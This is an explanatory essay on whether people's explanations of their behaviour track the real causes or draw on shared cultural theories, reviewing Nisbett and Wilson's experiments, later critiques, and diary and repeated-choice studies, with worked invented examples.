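# Do people's explanations of events and behaviour reflect the true causes or cultural templates?

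## What the question asks and how an answer can be tested

People readily explain their choices, moods and misfortunes. The explanations mostly sound sensible, but it is harder to find out whether they are true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give the example of a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party and answers that he liked the people there. He may well be right. But someone who never went to the party could have given the same answer, because everybody knows that people tend to enjoy parties when they like the other guests. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the man relies on the same common knowledge. In effect, he asks himself why people enjoy parties, finds the obvious answer, and quickly checks it against his private information, such as whether his six worst enemies were in the room. If they were not, he reports that he liked the people.

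The man's answer is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account given after an event or action of why it happened. It also fits a cultural template, which is a pattern of explanation that members of a group share and can apply to new events. Nisbett and Wilson use a wider term, a priori causal theory, for a belief held before the event about what usually causes what. Culture supplies some of these beliefs as explicit rules, like the one behind a card player's remark that she trumped because she had nothing left in the suit. Others are tacit, like the belief that lets people conclude, without being taught, that Amy is cheerful because Jim gave her flowers. But people also form causal theories from their own experience, as when a golfer notices that a bad round makes him grouchy, and when they face something quite new they can look for a cause that merely resembles the effect. The theories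 people already hold also affect what they learn from experience. Nisbett and Wilson cite studies by Chapman and Chapman in which people overlooked strong regularities when they had no theory that led them to look, and saw regularities that did not exist when they held a theory that predicted them.

### Truth, source and justification

People often confuse three questions about an explanation: whether it is true, where the person got it, and whether it names the cause of the person's action or justifies that action.

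An explanation is faithful when it names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, and plausible when it sounds right to its audience. Many explanations are both, so the fact that everybody gives an explanation is no objection to it. A driver who says she stopped because the light was changing gives a stock reason, but it is almost certainly correct, because she was following the rule she cites. Nisbett and Wilson say they do not think most causal theories are wrong. On their account, people err when they apply a reasonable theory to a case it does not fit, as when an insomniac blames worry for a bad night caused by an overheated room.

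The source of a person's explanation affects how far we can trust their next one. People who explain their own behaviour by applying a theory will be right only when the theory fits, so they can miss unusual causes that they would identify if they could observe the causes directly.

Definitions of confabulation differ on this point. In the plain sense, confabulation is a false explanation that someone gives sincerely (someone who knows the story is untrue is lying). The philosopher Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to count an explanation as confabulation when it does not rest on the relevant evidence, even if it happens to be true, because people who lack the evidence can still hit on the truth by accident. That is a fair point, but her definition makes the source of an explanation part of the word's meaning. If we keep "confabulation" for false explanations, we can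 say both that the man at the party was right and that he got his answer from a template.

The three questions are hardest to separate when people justify their choices. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say that they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia took it because she believed it was the brightest, so she gives her reason correctly even though the pairs are identical. Roberto took it because of its position, without knowing this, so his answer is a confabulation. Position also influenced Swati, but she understood "why did you choose it?" as a request for a good reason to choose it. She therefore named a quality that makes stockings worth having and was not describing the cause of her choice.

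Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks psychologists have been careless about the difference between the considerations on which a person acts and the facts that explain why those considerations moved him. In his example, Professor Moody marks essays according to his mood but believes that he marks on merit. A mention of Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian, though in another mood he might have found it imaginative. If asked why he gave a low mark, Moody will say that the essay was pedestrian. For Sandis that is a correct report of Moody's reason, although Moody has no idea what made him see the essay that way. His answer therefore doesn't tell the student what would have earned a better mark. Some of what passes for self-deception may well be of this kind.

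Sometimes a person's stated reason neither caused their choice nor justifies it. In the blog post *Confabulation*, a narrator on a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya and cites Tim's confidence and experience. The preference really comes from the narrator's unwitting reaction to Arya's ethnicity and appearance. Confidence and experience are ordinarily good reasons to hire someone, but they do not justify choosing Tim over Arya, because she has as much of both.

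### Actors against observers

Asking the man at the party whether he is sure of his explanation will not show whether it is right. Nisbett and Wilson point out that judging an explanation plausible may feel just like introspection, and people seldom discover in daily life that their explanations are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can find some whenever he looks for it. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him.

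A researcher can get round this by measuring the causes independently. She varies a factor, leaves everything else alone, and compares the averages:

*true effect of a factor = mean response with the factor − mean response without it*

She then asks the actors, the people whose behaviour is in question, how much each factor influenced them. (The actor can also be a language model.) Separately, she gives observers a general description of the situation and asks them to guess. Finally she correlates each set of answers with the true effects. A correlation of 1 means that the answers rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, and −1 means that they run exactly opposite to it. The accuracy that the observers reach is the observer baseline. Privileged access is the ability to report something about one's own processing that an equally informed observer could not work out, and it requires the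 actors to do better than that baseline:

*correlation (actors' reports, true effects) > correlation (observers' guesses, true effects)*

Psychologists had taken any correct report as a sign of awareness. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this comparison to replace that criterion.

An invented example shows the difference. A researcher in a shop varies whether packets of coffee stand at eye level, have a reduced price and carry a new label. Packets at eye level sell at 8 an hour and packets elsewhere at 2, so the true effect of shelf position is 6 packets an hour. The effect of price is 2 and that of the label is 1. Buyers rate each factor's influence from 0 to 10, and they give position 0, price 5 and label 4. Observers who have never visited the shop guess the same ratings. In a second shop, where customers can see every shelf equally well, the true effects are 0 for position, 5 for price and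 4 for label, and buyers and observers give the same ratings as before.

| Invented figures | Shelf position | Price | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects, first shop | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| True effects, second shop | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Buyers' reports, both shops | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Observers' guesses, both shops | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Every row averages 3. In the first shop, the true effects differ from that average by 3, −1 and −2, and the reports differ from it by −3, 2 and 1. The products of these paired differences add up to −13. The squared differences in each row add up to 14, so the correlation is −13/14, or −0.93. Buyers and observers both report nearly the opposite of the true pattern. In the second shop, the same reports have a correlation of 1.00 with the true effects.

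In this hypothetical example, the buyers in both shops and the observers all take their answers from the common belief that people choose coffee on price and packaging, which happens to be correct for the second shop. A researcher who studied only that shop, without observers, would have concluded that its customers had perfect insight into their choices.

Still, a customer in the second shop who had perfect insight would also answer 0, 5 and 4. Matching answers do not prove a shared source, because she and the observers could reach the same numbers by different routes. And since the observers already score 1.00, she cannot outscore them. Adair and Spinner (1981) made a related complaint in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson confounded the test by treating the similarity of actors and observers as evidence that actors lack access. Agreement on a wrong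 answer, as in the first shop, is better evidence of a common source, because it cannot come from both groups being right. Even then, some buyers might know that they grabbed the nearest packet and prefer not to admit it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that a wish not to look foolish, or a sense of what the experimenter expected, could have affected some of their results.

An actor can beat the baseline without having observed the workings of his own mind, simply because he knows more facts. A man who knows that he can't stand strangers slapping him on the back will explain his irritation better than an onlooker would, but only because he knows how he usually reacts. This is why the definition includes the words "equally informed". For experts such as stockbrokers, Nisbett and Wilson suggest stricter comparisons. A researcher could ask a broker what weight he gives to earnings or growth before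 he sees any stocks, or ask him what weights the average broker uses. The researcher could then check whether the broker's later report about himself predicts his choices any better than these answers do.

In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. The objection has some force here, because a sceptic can conclude that actors lack access to the causes of their behaviour if they identify those causes less accurately than observers do, but can attribute greater accuracy to facts that only the actors know. The stricter comparisons avoid this problem only to the extent that researchers manage to give observers the same facts.

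The experiment can also miss real causes. A buyer who says "I had run out of coffee" may have named one, but if every customer in the shop wanted coffee, that cause never varied, so the experiment can't measure its effect. Nisbett and Wilson accept a version of this point, acknowledging that people who denied the influence of the tested factor may often have been right that something else mattered more. Group averages can also hide the one buyer who did choose on price and said so.

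*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that sceptics have tested whether people know what causes a mental process, not whether they can introspect the process itself. A buyer might know that she hesitated, compared two packets and settled on one, without knowing that its place on the shelf led her to choose it. If she did no better than the observers at identifying that cause, this would not show that she was wrong about having hesitated. But her account of the hesitation would still be a poor answer to why she bought that packet.

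### One cause, two cultures

Comparing actors with observers reveals little about the influence of culture, because the two groups usually share the same culture. To test that influence, a researcher needs to compare how people from different cultures explain results that have the same cause. If their explanations differ, the cause cannot account for the difference, and culture has shaped at least one of the explanations.

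Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the first shop opens a branch abroad, where the true effects are again 6, 2 and 1. Customers at home say they bought the coffee for its price, while customers abroad say they bought it for the label. The purchases had the same causes in both countries, so something else must explain the different answers. If the two groups are otherwise alike, culture is the obvious candidate. Neither answer is false, because price and label each had a small effect, but both groups left out the large one. Cultural variation therefore does not prove error, and the researcher still needs the true effects to learn how far each group is from the truth. Identical answers would not have ruled out culture either, since two countries may share a template.

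In real cases, it is hard to make sure that a cause has the same effect on everyone. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a party with a loud, lively band. An 18-year-old says afterwards that the music made the party better. A 40-year-old, imagining himself there, expects that it would have made the party worse. Each is probably right, because the same music would raise the enjoyment of one and lower that of the other, so their disagreement does not prove that either is mistaken.

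Nisbett and Wilson add that the 40-year-old could probably predict the 18-year-old's answer quite well if he knew that subculture. The choice of observers therefore also matters, because observers who do not know the actors' subculture will guess badly, and the actors will then do better than them even without privileged access.

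## Stockings and a job applicant: the 1977 experiments on reported reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from an experiment with nylon stockings. Under the guise of a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or the interviewer was mad.

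Nisbett and Wilson came across this effect by accident, while trying and failing to manipulate the smell of the garments. They also found it among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. They are unsure of the cause, but guess that shoppers like to look around before they commit themselves, so they pass over the garments they see early, on the left, in favour of later ones on the right. No direct replication of the stocking study has come to light, so the four-to-one figure rests on 52 people.

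The stockings study is unusually clear in one respect, because the pairs did not differ and so nothing about the knit or sheerness could explain why someone chose one pair over another. An outsider would probably have cited quality too, but Nisbett and Wilson report no observers' guesses for this study.

They did collect observers' guesses for a study of word association. In it, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then named the first thing that came to mind in various categories. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when the experimenter asked for a detergent. All eight prompts worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining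 an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

Many of these explanations could be true, even though the students left out a real cause, the prompt. If 20 out of 100 prompted students gave a target answer, about 10 of them would have given it without the prompt, and nobody can tell which 10. Even a student who did need the prompt might not have thought of Tide if his mother had bought another brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that a prompt may have been necessary for an answer without being sufficient.

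When the experimenter asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students were really aware of the influence. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number the word pairs had probably influenced. This ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some target words no student reported an influence, while for others far more students reported one than had probably been influenced. Observers who only heard the study described tended to pick out the same word pairs as the students. Both groups' answers correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' true effects.

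### The job applicant

Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows then designed an experiment to test the theory. If it was right, people would explain one of their judgments well and three others badly. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre, including a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of an interview with the centre's director.

Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts. The applicant's file either made it clear that she was physically attractive or did not describe her looks, and either credited her with superb academic results or left them out. In some versions she had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk, and in some she had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some readers that they would meet her and others that they would meet a different applicant. They varied the five facts independently, which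 allows 32 combinations, so they could measure the true effect of each one.

Each reader judged how much she liked the applicant, how intelligent the applicant was, how sympathetic the applicant would be to clients' problems, and how flexibly the applicant would deal with clients. The reader then rated, on seven-point scales, how much the facts had raised or lowered each judgment. Observers, who never saw a file, imagined knowing, for instance, that someone was quite attractive, and said how that would affect their liking for the person.

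The researchers expected accurate reports about intelligence, because they thought the culture specifies fairly clearly what should count as a sign of it. They expected poor reports about the other judgments, and had chosen those judgments partly for that reason. Social psychologists had already found some surprising influences on them, such as people's tendency to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet that person.

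| Judgment | Actors' reports and observers' guesses | Actors' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Both predictions held, and the readers were no more accurate than the observers on any of the four judgments. On intelligence the readers were very accurate, but the observers were at least as accurate, and their guesses correlated .98 with the true effects. On the other three judgments the readers' accuracy was roughly nil, and the observers did about as badly.

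These correlations are imprecise because each one compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact. With so few pairs, a correlation has to reach about .88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The .84 and the .77 would not pass it alone, and a figure like .14 leaves the true level of accuracy very uncertain. One large effect can also produce a high correlation. Suppose that good academic results raised the intelligence ratings by 2 points and the other four facts changed them by 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, while readers reported effects of 2 for the academic results and −0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 for the rest. The correlation would be .94 even though the readers got the direction of all four small effects wrong. The real readers may have done much better, but a correlation of .94 could mean little more than that they knew good grades make a person seem intelligent.

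Still, Nisbett and Bellows predicted the pattern in advance, and the match between actors and observers appeared on all four judgments.

### Where the shared answers came from

Actors and observers agreed even where both were wrong, although the observers had no memory of reading a file to draw on. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same general beliefs about what influences what. They saw the same pattern in experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had shown that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when other witnesses are present. The subjects denied that the other witnesses had influenced them, however Latané and Darley put the question. People who only heard about the experiments also predicted that the witnesses would make no difference.

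Nisbett and Wilson suggest that when people have to explain themselves, they first turn to a "pool of culturally supplied explanations" for that kind of behaviour.

The experiments are much better evidence that people share beliefs about causes than that those beliefs come from their culture. Nisbett and Wilson give four origins for causal theories: explicit rules, tacit beliefs, personal experience, and a resemblance between cause and effect. Only the first two are cultural. Strangers who have had similar experiences, or who see the same resemblances, could give the same explanation without having learned it from anyone.

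Resemblance seems to account for a result that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the swinging cord. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, before he set the other cord swinging. All of these people said that the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. This mistake is hard to explain by a cultural rule, but a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does.

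Not every mistaken explanation is a stock one, either. In an earlier experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave some subjects a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These subjects then accepted four times as much electric current as subjects who could attribute such symptoms only to the shocks. When asked why he had taken so much, one typical subject said that he used to build radios when he was 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. The idea that people get used to things is widely shared, but the radios came from his own life. People who draw on a shared idea still have to supply the details, so an observer who knew the idea could not have guessed this whole answer.

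The job-applicant experiment could not separate these origins. Nisbett and Bellows did not compare readers from different cultures, and they assumed, without measuring it, that the culture gives clearer guidance about intelligence than about liking. Their results are consistent with a cultural source, but the results would look the same if all the readers and observers had learned from similar personal experiences.

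### Objections to the design

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations in their small studies largely because they expected people to explain them wrongly. The studies therefore can't show how often ordinary explanations are mistaken. However, the attempt to select for errors mostly failed. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. Their predictions were no better than their subjects' reports, presumably because the two psychologists were also relying on plausible theories.

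A more serious complaint is that each subject saw only one version of the situation. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never read the same file without it. The researchers couldn't have worked out the coffee's effect from her answers alone either, without the other group to compare. *Self-reports on mental processes* (Nihm, 1984) describes the ideal recipe for proving that people lack self-insight: deceive them, show different people different versions, and ask them to identify what the experimenter changed. Nisbett defended the design in a 1980 book with Lee Ross, arguing that people in ordinary life don't meet the same man twice, once warm and once cold, yet still claim to know why they dislike him. That seems a fair reply for anyone interested in everyday explanations. It also suggests a less mysterious reason for the errors: whatever access people have to their own minds, they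 often lack the comparison that would show them the cause.

The wording of the questions may also have led people to answer from theories instead of memory. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied how people report their thoughts, made this point in 1980 about the shock experiment. The interviewer told each man that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he supposed he had. A man might well find it easier to answer by thinking about what sort of person tolerates shocks than by searching his memory of the experiment, which the question did not clearly ask him to do.

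Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects work out what an experimenter expects of them, undermines the data. Researchers sometimes check for such cues by describing an experiment to people who take no part in it and asking how they would respond. If their answers match those of the real subjects, the cues alone may have produced the subjects' answers. Nisbett and Wilson's observers were in much the same position, so the match that Nisbett and Wilson took as evidence of shared causal theories might also be evidence of shared guesses about what the experimenter wanted.

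In the studies where people claimed influences that did not exist, they may well have been answering politely. In one of these, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. But when the experimenter showed the description to those who had read it in the story and asked about its effect, 86% said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the story without it predicted almost the same effect. People who have just called a story moving may feel that it is polite to say yes when asked whether a grim detail added to its impact.

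But the objection does not fit all the results equally well. Nisbett and Wilson also showed students a documentary, either with a power saw running in the corridor or with the projector out of focus, and then apologised for the poor conditions. Neither disturbance changed the students' ratings. Of those who had heard the saw, 55% said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% said so about the poor focus. If the apology alone had produced the answers, the two figures should have been closer. And with the stockings, the interviewer's question about position practically suggested the right answer, yet people rejected it. Nisbett and Wilson allow that they may have been afraid of looking silly, but that fear would come from a shared idea of what counts as a respectable reason, which would itself be a kind of template.

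The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake the causes of a decision for the decision itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes introspection as a way of learning about mental states or processes that are happening now or have only just passed. A shopper explaining a choice she has already announced may instead be working out a likely reason.

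Nisbett and Wilson would accept much of this. They say their studies cannot show that people could never be accurate, because that would require interrupting people in the middle of a judgment, telling them to watch their own thinking, and training them to do so. They claim only that any access people have to their own mental processes is too weak to yield accurate answers a few seconds or minutes later.

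### What averages can hide

Smith and Miller criticised the statistical analysis in the job-applicant experiment. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged over all their readers, so Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each reader's judgments with her own reports. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they found small but significant correlations. Readers who said that a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on the relevant item.

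Both analyses can be right. Suppose the spilled coffee makes Anna like the applicant 2 points more and makes no difference to Ben, but both believe that clumsiness puts people off. Anna reports an effect of −1 and Ben an effect of −3. Their average report is −2 when the true average is +1, so as a group they are badly wrong. But Anna correctly reports a more favourable effect than Ben. She may have some knowledge of her own reaction and still use a misleading theory to describe it.

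But Smith and Miller's evidence has a weakness. A reader who had just given the applicant a high score could infer from that score that the facts in the file must have pleased her. She would then seem to have noticed their influence, though she had only looked at her own answer. An observer who saw the score could have made the same inference.

Other studies of individuals have produced conflicting results. In France, Nicole Dubois and François Le Poultier asked teachers to evaluate a pupil who had filled in a questionnaire about whether he explained events by his own actions. The teachers who said they had ignored the questionnaire showed the strongest bias in favour of pupils who explained events this way. Pascal Pansu ran a similar study in which business executives evaluated a job applicant, and the executives who said they had considered the applicant's answers were the ones swayed by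 them. Executives are unlikely to have an insight into their own judgments that teachers lack. Perhaps teachers are more reluctant to admit to such a preference, or executives consider it a proper ground for hiring.

The obvious remedy is to have each person make many judgments, so that the researcher can calculate the true effects for that person alone. Peter White did this in 1980, and Morris and colleagues returned to the approach in 2025. White's subjects rated how much they would like 32 fictitious people and reported how much each item of information had mattered, some straight after each rating and others a week later. White reasoned that after a week people would have forgotten their thinking and have to fall back on theories. Those who reported at once were more accurate about three of the five traits. When he averaged across his subjects, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the advantage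 disappeared.

This looked like a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson, although they too had predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped over time. They thought this would happen because people forget what was there to influence them, and so no longer consider a real cause. The finding itself may not be reliable. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of White's data that found no evidence that memory of the process had made the reports more accurate.

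In a 1981 study by Peter Wright and Peter Rip, 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges. Each family member then reported what had mattered in their own ranking and estimated what had mattered to the others. The reports were significantly more accurate than the estimates. This was a demanding comparison, because the relatives making the estimates had done the same task and had known the person for years. In a follow-up experiment, Wright and Rip led some people to rely heavily on things that most applicants ignore. These people tended to describe their own choices less accurately than people who had chosen on conventional grounds.

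Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis estimated the size of the actors' advantage in 1982. They warned everybody beforehand to expect questions about what had influenced their judgments. The actors' reports correlated .42 with the actual influences, but this fell to .15 when Kraut and Lewis removed what naive observers could have guessed. The actors' reports therefore accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the observers' guesses had left unexplained. This remainder was very small, but it was reliable, which counts against the view that actors know nothing extra.

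MacCoun tested whether actors would do better if they paid attention. In all, 146 students took part in his experiment, which used 32 short descriptions of people, each giving the person's sex, intelligence, looks, sociability and politics. The actors rated how much they would like each person. He told some to think aloud, told others to watch how they formed their judgments, and gave the rest no special instructions. Each observer read the same descriptions, heard a tape of one actor at work and saw that actor's ratings, so the observer, like the actor, could notice that attractive people were getting higher ratings.

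The reports had an average correlation of .35 with the true influences, well above chance. But the actors were not reliably more accurate than their observers, and neither thinking aloud nor careful attention made a reliable difference. MacCoun's groups had only 5 to 11 students each, so he could easily have missed an advantage the size of Kraut and Lewis's. He points out that the students' ordinary theories about liking seem to have been fairly good for this task, which would have left the actors little room to do better. He also suggests that the observers may not have needed a theory, because they could have noticed their own reactions to the cards and assumed that the actor felt the same. That would naturally explain why actors and observers agreed when both were right, but it explains their shared mistakes less easily.

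### When the common theory is the cause

Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partly repeated the job-applicant experiment with 96 business students. They kept three of the facts (the academic record, the spilled coffee and the accident) and the same four judgments, giving twelve true effects to compare with twelve reported ones. They also added a comparison between two tasks. Half the students had to imagine that they were hiring staff and form an overall impression of the applicant. The other half had to memorise as many details of the file as they could, and learned only afterwards that they would have to judge her.

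The reports of students who formed an impression correlated only .25 with the true effects, much as Nisbett and Bellows would have expected. The correlation was .97 for students who memorised the file.

Beauvois and Cambon found that the two groups gave very similar explanations (their reports correlated at .85), which counts against the idea that the memorisers explained themselves better because the facts were still fresh in their minds. The groups differed in their judgments, and the true effects in one had practically no relation to those in the other (−.02). Students who had formed an impression liked the applicant better if she had spilled her coffee, and tended to think less well of her if she had been in an accident. The coffee did not affect the memorisers' judgments, and they thought the accident would make her more sensitive to other people's problems, which is what most people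 would expect.

Beauvois and Cambon propose that students who form an impression draw small conclusions as they read and soon forget what prompted them. A student who is busy memorising draws few such conclusions. When she unexpectedly has to give an opinion, she bases it on a theory of what an accident or a good degree normally implies about a person. If she then uses the same theory to explain her opinion, her explanation is correct.

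The students who had formed an impression can serve as observers of the memorisers, since they had judged the applicant differently. Their reports about themselves had a correlation of .85 with the true effects among the memorisers, so they described other people's reasons far better than their own. The memorisers' own reports had a slightly higher correlation, .97, but with twelve pairs of figures this is not much evidence that they also had private knowledge of their reasons.

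Nisbett and Wilson had expected people who work by rules, such as university admissions officers and car mechanics, to be reasonably accurate about how they reach their decisions, because someone taught them what to look for and they regularly find out whether they have applied the rules correctly.

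## Diaries and repeated choices: one person's explanation against that person's record

The job-applicant study could not show what had influenced any particular reader, because each reader judged only one file. Researchers can find this out for one person if they have many of her judgments or many days of her diary. If Clara keeps a diary, a researcher can subtract her mean mood on dull days from her mean mood on sunny days, and do the same for sleep, workload and anything else she records. These differences are her own weights, which show how much each thing matters to her mood. The researcher can then compare them with what she says matters.

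People differ in how strongly the same influence affects them, so it helps to estimate its weight separately for each person. Denissen (2008) linked the online diaries of 1,233 people to weather-station records and found that the weather had only a small effect on mood on average. But some people were significantly more sensitive to it than others, especially to the length of the day, and standard personality traits did not explain who they were. Someone whose mood sinks in winter may therefore well be right to blame the short days, even though she is repeating a very common belief. An observer who knew only the average would wrongly conclude that the weather hardly matters to her. *Daily variability in mood and subjective cognitive function*, a diary study of young adults, similarly reports moderate differences in how closely people's sense of their own mental sharpness followed their mood.

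Diaries are weaker than experiments in one respect, because nobody assigns the good and bad days at random. Suppose Clara sleeps longest on Saturdays, when she has no lectures. Her diary will show better moods after long nights even if the free day is what cheers her up. Or she may sleep badly because she is unhappy. If she says that sleep doesn't affect her mood, her diary will seem to show that she is wrong, though she could be right.

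### Five weeks of moods

In 1982, Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, published a diary study with Laser and Stone. College students rated their mood every day for five weeks and noted things that might predict it, such as how well they had slept and the day of the week. They then estimated how well each had predicted their mood. A separate group of students guessed how strongly the same things are related to people's moods on average.

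*To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a lecture by Wilson, reports that the diarists had some idea of what predicted their moods but made several errors, and that the strangers' answers mirrored theirs. Wilson said that people have privileged information that helps them understand themselves, but that "it doesn't seem to give us much advantage over strangers". He and his colleagues attributed the match to theories that the diarists and the strangers shared, much as he and Nisbett had explained earlier matches.

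This result is striking because the diarists had lived through all 35 days and written them down, while the strangers weren't guessing about any particular diarist. A student with unusual weights should have beaten the strangers easily if she knew how her weights were unusual. Either few students had unusual weights, or those who did were largely unaware of it. Denissen's findings make the second explanation more likely, at least for the weather.

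Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer an account of memory that suggests why private information could help people and still give them so little advantage. They argue that people can reliably report information they attended to, either while it is still in mind or by remembering it later. When a researcher asks for something people never attended to, people have to infer it. A diarist may have noticed on Tuesday that she was tired and gloomy, but she could not have observed on any one day how her sleep and mood were related over five weeks. To estimate that relationship, she has to recall some of the days and generalise from them.

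Ericsson and Simon compare this kind of task to the judgments of frequency that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied. People in those studies judged events to be common if examples came to mind easily, and they made large errors as a result. A diarist who vividly remembers one dreadful Monday after a sleepless night may similarly give sleep too much weight. Her memories could make her more accurate than the shared theory about one influence and less accurate about another, which would leave her about as accurate overall as a stranger.

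People are not very good at forecasting their own moods. In *Forecasting feelings*, Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues had 30 people predict their moods at the start of each day and each week for a fortnight. The predictions were better than chance, but they explained less than 10% of the variation in daily mood. This is only weak evidence about how well people explain their moods, because someone may know exactly how a quarrel affects her without being able to predict that she will have one that day.

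### How women remembered their periods

Diaries can also show whether a shared theory changes what people remember. McFarland, Ross and DeCourville (1989), in *Women's theories of menstruation and biases in recall of menstrual symptoms*, studied the belief that women feel worse during their periods. Women rated their physical and emotional symptoms in daily questionnaires. Some later recalled how they had felt during their last period, and others how they had felt between periods. The researchers also measured how strongly the women believed in menstrual distress.

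In the daily ratings, physical symptoms varied with the menstrual cycle but emotional symptoms did not. McFarland and colleagues found that, among women who recalled their period, those who believed more strongly that menstruation causes distress exaggerated their symptoms more. Suppose two women each rated their distress during their period at 4 out of 10. The one who doubts that menstruation causes distress might later remember a 4, while the one who firmly believes it might remember a 6.

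How women remembered feeling between periods was unrelated to their theories of menstruation. If the believers were simply gloomier people who remember everything as worse than it was, they should have exaggerated how bad they felt on those days too.

The belief is widespread. *Men's and women's attitudes and beliefs about the menstrual cycle* describes a survey of 239 students at three colleges, in which both men and women believed that women have certain symptoms linked to the cycle. The men have no cycles of their own, so they must have got this belief from what other people told them or from watching women. The job-applicant study could not rule out personal experience in this way.

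McFarland and colleagues suggest that women's experience also contributes to the belief. The physical discomfort is real, but women may overestimate how closely their mood follows it, or blame their period for a bad mood that has another cause. Biased memory may then sustain the belief, since a woman who remembers her last period as worse than it was has more reason to expect the next one to be bad. If this is right, the common explanation is accurate about physical discomfort, and people go wrong when they extend it to emotions.

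Daily ratings may not be a pure record of how women felt. *Premenstrual symptoms (1977)* reports an experiment in which researchers led some women to believe that they were premenstrual and others that they were between periods, whatever their actual phase. The first group reported significantly more of several physical symptoms, such as water retention. Beliefs can therefore influence what people report about the present as well as the past. They may also influence mood itself, since Totterdell and colleagues found that people's moods were more likely to improve when they expected them to. But this does not undermine the main finding about emotions, because if the women's beliefs had affected their daily ratings, moods should have looked worse during periods, and the ratings showed no such change.

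The finding is about average mood, which could stay flat even if some women's mood does get worse during their period. If one of these women blames her period for feeling low, her explanation is both conventional and correct, but showing this would take a diary covering several of her cycles.

### One hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided the main weakness of diaries by controlling the possible influences themselves. In three of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, which were imaginary homes to rent in Studies 1A and 1B and real films in Study 2. A table described each pair on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, or a film's plot, dialogue and cinematography. The attributes varied between pairs, so the researchers could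 work out how much each one influenced a person's choices.

Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to describe it. The choices between films had a small real consequence, because participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts, or heuristics, and said how well each one described what they had done.

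The researchers then needed to find out what people had really done. In the standard theory of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, and adds up the results:

*value of a home = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … + weight₉ × score₉*

The first shortcut is to choose on a single attribute. The second is to decide which attributes matter and weight those equally. The third is to consider which home is better on each attribute, but not by how much. A person can use none of these shortcuts, one of them, or a compatible pair, which gives six possible methods.

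An invented example shows how the methods can differ. Home A scores 0.9 for size, 0.5 for its kitchen and 0.4 for quiet. Home B scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The person's weights are 0.5 for size and 0.3 each for the kitchen and quiet.

| Method (invented figures) | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.48 | A |
| Size only | 0.9 | 0.3 | A |
| All three attributes count equally | 1.8 | 1.4 | A |
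| Only which home is better on each attribute | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |

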